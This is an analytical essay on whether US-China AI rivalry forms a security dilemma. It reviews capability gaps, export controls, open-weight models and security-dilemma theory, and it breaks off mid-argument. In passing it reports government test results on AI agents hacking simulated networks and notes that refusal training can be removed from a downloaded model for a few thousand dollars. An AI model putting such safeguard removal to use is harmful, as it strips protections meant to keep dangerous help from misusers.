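# The Security Dilemma in US-China AI Competition and the Spread of Suspicion to Biological Weapons

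## The rivalry and the technologies in question

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of military and economic strength. Scholars of international relations ask whether their competition is a security dilemma, a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, regardless of intent. A second question is whether distrust over AI changes how each government interprets the other's conduct in other fields, especially biological research, where much of the work that protects people from disease could also serve a weapons programme. Understanding either question requires some facts about the technology and about how little states can do to hold one another to a promise.

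### What the systems do and who builds them

The competition centres on large language models, which are programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text and computer code until they can produce both on request. Developers can also give a model tools, such as a web browser, and let it work through a long task step by step. A model used this way is called an agent.

By mid-2026 the best AI models made few errors on graduate-level science questions or routine software repair. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. In it, the top American scores were over 95 per cent on science questions written by PhD-level experts and about 90 per cent on fixing a set of faults from real software projects.

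Hacking tests give a better idea of what an agent can do alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two most reliable models had completed the full attack in six and seven out of ten attempts, respectively. The simulation has no defenders monitoring the network, and its designers deliberately left a way in, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target.

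OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American AI developers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). All of these are companies, although CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party leaves no real boundary between private firms, the state and the army. American firms have far more money behind them. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put US private AI investment at $285.9 billion and counted 50 notable American models to China's 30.

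### How large the gap is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Analysts usually measure the lag by comparing a Chinese model's release date with that of an American model of equal ability. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag since 2023 averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, using data through December 2025. In April 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, it judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, spoke of six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. CNAS estimated three to twelve months, also in June, according to the Chinese translation of its report that the business site Huxiu published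 as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

Other figures sound much smaller. Stanford's index, published in April, put the difference in performance at 2.7 per cent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent and called that the lowest on record. Stanford's figure was lower, so the two presumably use different measures.

Percentages like these compare scores, and scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. CAISI deals with this by placing all models on a single scale of ability, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A gain of that size would raise a model's chance of solving a hard task from 50 to about 91 per cent, but would raise its chance on an easier task only from 91 to 99 per cent. In CAISI's own results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of advanced school mathematics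 problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. The gap was wider on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored about 42 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 80. A gap of 3 per cent and a gap of eight months can therefore both be accurate.

CAISI also keeps PortBench private so that developers can't train on its questions, deliberately or by accident. Keeping tests private seems to matter a good deal. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum analysis, estimated that freely downloadable models lag behind other models by eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones.

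Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 cast doubt on the estimates. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the model placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until June, in a general ranking by the evaluation platform Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, estimated the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

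Kimi K3 trailed the strongest American models when government testers measured its hacking ability. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for those models. UK AISI and CAISI also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. A model can evidently rank near the top overall and still be well behind in a field that matters to armies and intelligence services.

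By the autumn the gap in cybersecurity looked narrower too. After a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded on 20 November that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in the field. Its chief example was a Zhipu model that, according to an American developer in September, could build complete exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a way in) about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is still a lag of about five months, but the larger change may be that anyone can download the Zhipu model. A week after the committee's report, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) instead described a possible lag of up to nine months, with export controls among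 the causes.

These comparisons cover only models that testers could access. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good private systems, and American companies also hold models back. Outsiders can't tell how far apart the two countries' best unreleased systems are.

Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is the right thing to measure. CNAS prefers to assess what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, since a model that can run a hacking campaign unaided threatens the United States whether or not an American model is better. For UK AISI, the lag still matters in practice because it is the time defenders have to prepare, using the strongest closed models, before similar abilities reach everyone. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that this time had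 shrunk to between four and seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025.

### Computing power, export controls and open weights

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's output, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Specialists call the capacity to do this arithmetic computing power, or "compute", and count it in single operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Its estimates for two 2025 models are 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, and 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as much, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though it labels both speculative. Running a finished model also takes computing power, so a developer with more of it can serve more users or run more agents.

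The arithmetic happens on AI chips, which are processors that carry out many multiplications at once. Companies link thousands of them together in data centres. Very few firms can make the best chips, and most of these come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Export controls, rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad without a licence, focus on chips because they are physical objects with few makers. A government can at least try to track them, whereas research ideas cross borders freely. The American-led restrictions cover both the most advanced chips and the machines for making them (Associated Press, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

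Observers disagree about how much the controls hold China back. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the chips and data for a competitive frontier model. But in July, the Chinese electronics company Huawei showed a large AI computing system of its own in Shanghai. O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, took this as a sign that China increasingly has the domestic hardware it needs. Developers can also use less computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. CNAS and the House Homeland Security Committee accuse Chinese firms of distilling American models without permission.

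A trained model's weights are stored in a file. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps that file private and lets customers use the model only through an interface the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, but there are exceptions. OpenAI published the weights of a model in August 2025, and Alibaba kept those of Qwen3-Max private. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index.

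A developer that publishes an open model cannot withdraw the copies on other people's computers or cut off users who misuse them, as it could with a closed model. Users can also remove the training that makes an open model refuse dangerous requests. The House committee estimates that doing this to Zhipu's September model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Export controls on chips cannot stop the spread of a file already in circulation, though anyone who has the file still needs chips to run it.

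### Military uses and dual use

Armed forces use AI in four main ways. In intelligence analysis, software sorts satellite images, intercepted messages and other material faster than people can. In command support, it combines reports from many sources into one picture of the battlefield and suggests courses of action to a commander. Autonomous weapons, such as some drones, can find and strike a target with little or no human control after launch. In cyber operations, AI agents search an opponent's networks for flaws and write the code to exploit them.

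Qi Haotian, a scholar at Peking University, wrote in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (June 2026) that both countries had already built AI widely into their weapons and support systems and were exploring its use in command. Qi was writing about AI in general. According to the CNAS report, in Huxiu's translation, leading Chinese large language models can support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy needs and slow responses have kept the Chinese military from deploying them widely.

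Much of this technology is dual use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends. The clearest example in AI is finding software flaws, because a model that is good at it helps both companies repairing their products and attackers trying to break into them. In August 2026, Zhipu announced that its GLM-5.3 was so good at finding flaws that the company would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

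In biology, vaccine research can likewise be hard to tell apart from weapons work. To test a vaccine, scientists may have to grow the virus or bacterium that causes the disease and expose animals to it, sometimes as an airborne mist. Somebody preparing the same organism as a weapon would need many of the same skills and much of the same equipment, so a visitor to the laboratory could see the equipment without knowing its purpose.

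### Promises without an enforcer

No authority above states can reliably make them keep their word, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. The term does not imply disorder, since states sign treaties and mostly observe them. But a government that relies on another's promise bears the risk that the promise will be broken, so it has to judge the other's intentions. When a technology is dual use, knowing what the other side owns is not enough to establish what it intends.

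The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, puts governments in this position. Its members, including the United States and China, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. They may keep dangerous organisms and toxins for protective or other peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that those purposes justify, so whether a stock of anthrax is lawful depends largely on why a state has it. Unlike the treaty banning chemical weapons, the BWC has no inspectorate to visit sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

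## What a security dilemma is, and what it is not

The lack of an enforcer can push states into competition even when none of them wants anything the others have. John Herz named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Under anarchy, he argued, each group has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. This makes the others less secure, so they gather power too. The process has no natural end because no group can ever feel entirely safe. Herz thought it had occurred through most of known history and saw the nuclear standoff of 1950 as an extreme case.

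That year the British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same situation in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). He argued that people at war see only the enemy's sins, while historians who return to the war long afterwards often find two sides that were each half right, caught in "a terrible predicament". Governments did not have to be saintly for this to happen, since ordinary greed and wilfulness were enough. His *History and Human Relations* (1951) put more weight on fear, arguing that each side knows it means no harm and forgets that the other cannot see inside its mind. The reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* thought this carried Christian charity "almost to excess", because bad men always have some power. Later critics have made a similar complaint in more technical language.

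Most modern work on the security dilemma starts from the American political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted the dilemma with private life, where people can usually protect themselves without endangering anyone else. Bars on the windows, for example, keep burglars out without threatening the neighbours. But Britain, an island dependent on imports, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. Between the world wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis argued that British policy endangered Japan whether or not Britain wanted it to.

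A security dilemma needs four conditions. First, no authority will reliably protect a state that comes under attack. Second, both states mainly want to keep what they have, which makes them security seekers. Third, neither can be sure that the other wants only this, and even a state that trusts its neighbour's present government knows that the next one may have other aims. Fourth, the means each state has of protecting itself also threaten the other.

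Many descriptions of the dilemma add that the first state ends up less safe than it began. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, pointed out that this claim needs further argument. If Britain builds ten warships and Germany builds ten in reply, Britain loses the advantage its ships had given it, but it may be no worse off than before it built them. For both to become less safe, something else has to change. For example, German leaders might conclude from the ten ships that Britain is hostile, or the larger fleets might make a surprise attack more tempting.

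### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Jervis begins with a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who spots a rabbit can leave and be sure of a small meal, but then the others get nothing. Everyone prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit. Even so, a hunter who doubts that the others will stay may go after the rabbit, because he will go hungry if he stays and they leave.

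Two states may each have to choose whether to build up their arms (race) or hold back (restrain). The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice. They are illustrative, but their order follows Jervis's ranking of the outcomes.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both restrain, but whether a state should restrain depends on the probability, p, that the other will too. Restraint has a payoff of 4 if the other state restrains and 0 if it races, so its average payoff is 4p. Racing has a payoff of 3 if the other state restrains and 2 if it races, so its average payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better only when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. A government that puts the chance that the other will restrain at 60 per cent should race, even though it would prefer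 that neither did.

Now suppose that a state that restrains while its rival races suffers a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, and it beats racing only when p is above 6/7, about 86 per cent. A government that is 80 per cent confident in its rival would restrain in the first case and race in the second, because wrongly trusting the rival now does more harm, even though neither side's intentions have changed.

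Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it would have time to respond once an aggressor had revealed itself. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, might be in grave danger by then, so it interfered in its neighbours' politics early and often. Americans later had a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed one would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

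A state can therefore gain when its rival becomes harder to hurt. If being caught out were worth 1 in the example, restraint would be the better choice once p exceeded 1/2. Around 1960, some American defense analysts similarly argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. The drawback was that the United States would be less able to coerce the Soviet Union.

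The stag hunt also has two stable outcomes, one where both states show restraint and one where both race. A state has no reason to race if it expects the other to show restraint, but if it expects the other to race, showing restraint alone would get it 0 instead of 2. An initially unfounded fear can therefore sustain itself, because each state's arms give the other a good reason to arm.

Jervis distinguished the security dilemma from the stag hunt, listing it among the difficulties that international politics adds to the hunt. A hunter who chases a rabbit deprives the others of dinner but becomes no more able to attack them, whereas a state that arms often becomes more able to attack other states. Later theorists, including Glaser, have still used the hunt's ranking of outcomes to describe what two security-seeking states want.

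In a prisoner's dilemma, the other game that Jervis uses, at least one state can gain by exploiting the other's restraint. The table becomes a prisoner's dilemma if racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. If the rival restrains, racing now brings 5, compared with 4 for restraint. If the rival races, racing brings 2, compared with 0 for restraint. Racing is therefore the better choice at every value of p, and both states finish with 2 when they could have had 4. More trust would not help, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

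Repetition can help sustain restraint. Suppose the two states face the same choice repeatedly, and each restrains itself until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that races first gains one point in that round (5 instead of 4) but loses two points in every later round (2 instead of 4). Continued restraint is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three. This works only if each side can see what the other did, which is one reason Jervis favoured inspection and splitting large bargains into small steps, since a state that is cheated on a small step loses little and finds out early.

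An outsider cannot tell which game two states are playing just by seeing them race, since either game can lead to a race. The game may also depend on what kind of rival a state thinks it faces. Glaser notes that even a state that wants only security would see some value in expansion if its rival were expansionist, because a weaker rival would be less dangerous. Its preferences would then be those of a prisoner's dilemma.

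### Attack, defence and four possible worlds

Jervis also asked when one state's safety really does come at another's expense. His answer rests on two variables, the offence-defence balance and distinguishability.

The offence-defence balance refers to whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land or to protect one's own. It depends partly on cost. Suppose a state can offset each new dollar of its rival's attacking forces with 50 cents of defences. If one side spends an extra $100 million, the other answers with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the increases shrink until the race ends at about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the replies grow to $150 million, then $225 million, and keep growing.

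The other part is whether it is better to strike first or wait. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that expects war has a reason to start it, even if it would much prefer peace. Its opponent knows this and has the same reason. If waiting is safer, a frightened government can strengthen its defenses instead, and several governments can do so at once without endangering one another.

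The balance between offence and defence depends mainly on technology and geography. Oceans, mountains and rivers slow attackers. States have also tried to create obstacles. Russia, for example, chose a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder for any army, including Russia's, to move supplies across the border.

Distinguishability is how well an outsider can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. A state with only forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them threatens nobody. If such weapons are good enough for protection, states that only want security can recognise one another by what they buy. They also get a warning when a neighbour starts buying other kinds of weapons, and they can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack.

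Most weapons can be used for both attack and defense. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Tanks led the German advance into France in 1940, but a well-placed French tank reserve could have stopped it. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Expansionist states want fortifications too. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that countries in central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once German forts could keep France out of Germany. A state seeking security may also want attacking forces, to recover lost land or to help an ally.

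Jervis accepted all of this and asked only whether a given weapon was more useful for attack or for defence. Sir John Simon, then British foreign secretary, had argued at the talks that the lack of a sharp line between the two did not rule out clear cases on either side.

Combining the two variables gives four worlds. The examples are Jervis's.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
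|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: Europe before the First World War, as its leaders saw it | A dilemma, but a milder one: most periods of history |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but attack may succeed: missile submarines that an enemy can find (hypothetical) | Doubly stable: missile submarines that an enemy cannot find |

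In the doubly dangerous world, a state that wants only safety buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has the same reason to strike first. Where offensive and defensive forces look alike but defence is stronger, states still alarm one another, but each can safely respond slowly and with smaller forces than its rival's. Jervis thought that most of history fit this second case because attacking a prepared defender is usually hard.

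Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meaning of attack and defence. Neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, so each relied on being able to destroy its enemy after suffering a first strike. Missiles hidden in submarines suited that purpose. In the 1970s they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were of little use against the other side's submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Weapons that hunted submarines did threaten that ability, and a state could show that it was content with the existing situation by not building them. If submarine hunting worked well, attack would have the advantage even though states could tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Shields for cities were also threatening, because a state that could protect its own people might feel free to attack.

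Jervis's theory is harder to apply than the table suggests, because governments act on their beliefs about weapons that may be untested in battle. Before 1914, European leaders believed that the next war would be short and that whoever moved first would win, so they behaved as people do in the doubly dangerous world. But trenches and machine guns gave the defender an enormous advantage. If the leaders had known this, Germany and France could each have fortified their borders and waited. Based on the technology alone, Jervis puts the first decade of the twentieth century in the doubly stable world.

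States can sometimes ease a security dilemma by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The Japanese fleet was too small to beat the American fleet far from Japan, and the American fleet had no protected bases from which to attack Japan. For about a decade, each could defend its own waters but could do little harm in the other's.

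Critics doubt that the offence-defence balance explains as much as Jervis hoped. Glaser cites an unpublished paper by the political scientist James Fearon, who compared broad historical periods and found that the frequency of war ran counter to the theory's usual predictions. This finding seriously weakens any claim that technology that favours attack makes war more common, but it does less to weaken the narrower claim that a state has more to fear from a neighbour's army when that army can reach it.

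### Arms races, failed deterrence and conflicts of aims

A security dilemma is one possible cause of an arms race, though people often use the term as another name for the race itself. States may also race because one is planning a conquest, or because their arms industries have influence at home. The dilemma can also operate without an arms race, since states that seek safety through allies or territory can alarm their neighbours just as much. Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, complained that every few years he found some new region that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

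Failed deterrence is close to the opposite of a security dilemma. A state deters another by persuading it that an attack would do it more harm than good. Deterrence fails when an expansionist state decides that its opponent is too weak or too timid to inflict that harm. More arms and clearer threats might have prevented the resulting war, whereas in a security dilemma they help bring war closer. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* why this difference matters for American policy towards China and Russia. If they are greedy states, his term for expansionist ones, the standard advice is to strengthen the American military, show resolve and weaken them, but the same policy could make them more dangerous if they are insecure.

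A government can fail to recognize a security dilemma, but knowing about the dilemma can also lead it to see one where none exists. British leaders in the 1930s believed that the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, and they were quick to see Hitler as a man with limited and partly reasonable grievances. Jervis considered their policy well designed to avoid a needless conflict with a satisfied Germany, but Germany was not satisfied, and the policy helped to destroy Europe.

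Some disputes are conflicts of aims, in which two governments want things they cannot both have. In the debate over Taiwan, Jessica Chen Weiss and two co-authors argued in 2024 that Washington and Taipei were weakening deterrence by doing too little to assure Beijing of their intentions. *Scared Strait* (Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher, 2024) agreed that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats, but denied that China, Taiwan and the United States were in a security dilemma, which it understood as a problem between defensive-minded states. Beijing's declared aim is to bring the island under its rule and Taipei refuses, so they would still disagree even if they knew each other's intentions perfectly.

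It is still hard to say whether the dispute over Taiwan is a security dilemma, because Beijing already regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and so describes its own aim as defensive. States can also define "security" very broadly. In 1930 a French spokesman said it covered a nation's borders, its economic interests and the world's respect for it. Jervis observed that security in this sense is competitive almost by definition, since two states cannot both lead. It would be misleading to call such a rivalry a misunderstanding, even if both governments sincerely believed they were defending what was theirs.

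A security dilemma and a real conflict of interest can exist together. Two states can have a real dispute over territory and also fear each other more than the dispute warrants. Reassurance might then end the competition caused by the excess fear while leaving the competition over territory.

### Is competition unavoidable?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer accepts that anarchy makes states afraid but draws a much bleaker conclusion from it. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest of his *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), explains that structural realists all agree that states without a protector must look after themselves, but disagree about how much power a state will want. Defensive realists, including Jervis and Glaser, think a state will often settle for enough to be secure, while Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, thinks it will take as much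 as it can get.

He argues that no government can be certain what another wants, still less what it will want in twenty years, so the only reliable protection is to be stronger than every potential enemy. Gowan's summary in *A Calculus of Power* is that no state is ever satisfied, and that a great power well ahead of its rivals will probably behave more aggressively because it has both the means and the motive. If this is right, it hardly matters whether a rival seeks security or expansion, since fear will make both kinds of state act alike.

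Mearsheimer is surely right that certainty is out of reach, and Jervis concedes that no leader can bind a successor. Mearsheimer's step from uncertainty to constant competition is less convincing. Glaser argues that a government that lacks information about a rival has no reason to assume the worst, and that doing so can lead it into needlessly provocative policies. In the stag hunt above, a state had reason to show restraint if the probability that its rival would do the same was above 2/3, or above 6/7 when a mistake was more damaging. If the payoff for showing restraint while the rival did not were −16, the threshold would rise to 18/19, about 95 per cent. Mearsheimer's conclusion is therefore nearly correct for a state that a single mistake would destroy, but much less so for one that could recover.

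Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, attacks the same assumption from economics, arguing that because resources are scarce, Mearsheimer is wrong to treat national survival as an absolute goal. In practice, governments accept some risk to spend money on other things. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, called the theory a major advance but had reservations about its pessimism.

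Defensive realists also expect more variety in how states behave. In *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, Taliaferro argues that the international system rewards expansion only under certain conditions, and that states often expand because their leaders wrongly believe nothing else will make them safe. The naval agreement of 1922 fits this view better than Mearsheimer's, since both sides gave up military advantages they could have kept, but its collapse in the following decade offers some support for his.

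Randall Schweller, another political scientist, raises the opposite objection. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), he argued that if all states sought only security, they would have nothing to fear from each other. Their fear makes sense only if some state might be expansionist, and Schweller sees such states as the real source of conflict. Where one exists, there is no security dilemma, because arming against it is a sensible response to a real threat.

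Glaser argues that doubt about other states' motives is enough to make security seekers compete, since a state can be surrounded by them and not know it. Even knowing it would not quite remove the danger, because a state that wants only safety may attack if it is frightened enough. Its neighbour would have to know both that it was peaceful and that it was not afraid. Similarly, the stag hunt has two stable outcomes, so all the players can end up racing even though every one of them prefers mutual restraint.

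Schweller's objection still has some force as a warning against seeing security dilemmas everywhere. The less likely a rival is to be expansionist, the harder it is to explain how the fear began, and a scholar who finds a security dilemma behind every conflict has probably stopped looking for expansionist states. But identifying a state as expansionist does not settle how to respond to it. Glaser allows for states that are both greedy and insecure, meaning that they would like to expand but are also afraid. Threats may hold back such a state's greed while adding to its fear. Restraint may calm its fear enough to make up for the military strength that the other side gives up, though this depends on the case. Glaser considers one-sided concessions always a mistake only when the rival is greedy and already feels safe.

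## Why a lead in AI sought for defence can look like a threat

Whether the American and Chinese pursuit of AI fits this theory depends on what one country's lead would do to the other. The argument that it creates a security dilemma has four premises:

1. A state seeks the lead so that its rival cannot overtake it.
2. The lead would give it usable power over the rival.
3. The rival cannot tell a defensive lead from an offensive one.
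4. The rival can respond in ways that endanger the first state.

The argument needs all four conditions. If the leader wants to dominate, its rival is right to be afraid, and the two have a real conflict of aims. If the lead brings no usable power, the rival has little to fear. If the rival can see what the lead is for, it knows whether to relax or arm. If the rival has no means of responding, it can't make the leader regret having frightened it.

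Most of the debate concerns AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence would far surpass people at nearly all of it.

### Is the lead sought for safety?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reconstructs the American case for racing in order to criticise it. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. A government that believed both, whether in Washington or Beijing, would want to build superintelligence first even if it had no plans to use the advantage, because it could not accept a rival having it.

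Some influential Americans reason this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would completely dominate states without it. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended pursuing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

But the same people often want more than safety. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that Aschenbrenner's plan seemed to depend on either intimidating China into accepting American safety rules or disarming it and overthrowing its government. The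 Trump administration's declared aim is "global AI dominance". A Chinese official could feel threatened just by taking these statements at face value.

Other motives have little to do with security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tended to agree that the AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because the technology has so many civilian uses. One work compared it to the space race, in which prestige was a major goal. Companies also want profits, and Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all. They also doubt that Washington is doing so consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips.

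The first premise is therefore only partly true. But mixed motives do not solve the rival's problem, because a government could still use a lead that its companies built for profit.

### Would a lead give usable power?

Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for superintelligence to provide a decisive advantage. The first state to build it would have to pull ahead militarily very quickly, since slow improvement would give others time to catch up or interfere. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is very hard to conquer.

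A leap could happen if AI took over the work of improving AI, with each generation building a better one. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI. At that pace, the eight-month lead over DeepSeek that CAISI measured in April 2026 would equal nearly seven years of progress at the old rate.

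In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND argues that superintelligence will arrive much more slowly, through many small steps and at different times in different fields. He expects that scientists will still have to validate discoveries and factories will still have to make things, so many advantages will take years to become tangible. This is persuasive for submarines and missiles, but less so for hacking, where a better model can be used almost immediately.

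The greatest fear is that AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Countries hide nuclear weapons in submarines or move them around on trucks so that some would survive a first strike. AI might find these weapons by combining faint signals from many sensors. It might also improve missile defence enough to stop whatever survived, or break into the networks that carry launch orders. A country that could no longer retaliate would be at its rival's mercy, whatever the rival had originally intended.

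The political scientist James Fearon rejected this scenario in his contribution to a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), mainly on the grounds that a disarming strike needs an enormous number of things to go right at once. As an illustration, if an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising the figure for each launcher to 99.9 per cent still leaves nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker would also not know these percentages, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

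The defender can also make its nuclear weapons harder to find and disable. Fearon suggests adding decoys, moving weapons at random and cutting command systems off from outside networks. If AI made it possible to track submarines throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters. Missile defence also wouldn't stop bombs smuggled into the country in advance or sent by sea. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

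Even a vast economic lead has limited military value against a nuclear power that can still retaliate. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where strength counts, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where the side willing to run the greater risk may win. He concludes that the chance of a decisive advantage is too small to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

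Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence on the ground that nobody can define it. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and suggest that people guessing at the military limits of superintelligence may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives governments very little help in planning. Fearon complains that if AI may do anything physics allows, no policy can protect against it, including developing it first. He admits, though, that his countermeasures would fail against an AI that could control people's minds.

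Fearon's argument is strongest against the idea that AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, but a smaller advantage would be enough to create a security dilemma. He accepts that AI could weaken a country's existing deterrent for a time, and that the race to restore it would be costly and might be dangerous. He also thinks that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, at least until the defenders adapted. Such an advantage would not let either country conquer the other, but it could decide a war over Taiwan, which both take very seriously.

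A false belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous too. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on what it can do. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side might fear that the other was about to attack first.

### Can a rival tell what the lead is for?

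An inspector can count missiles and measure their range. AI is much harder to count, because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Tests of what a model can do are also imprecise and often wrong, according to Rendall and colleagues. Even a perfect test would only measure ability, and an ability such as finding software flaws is useful for both attack and defence.

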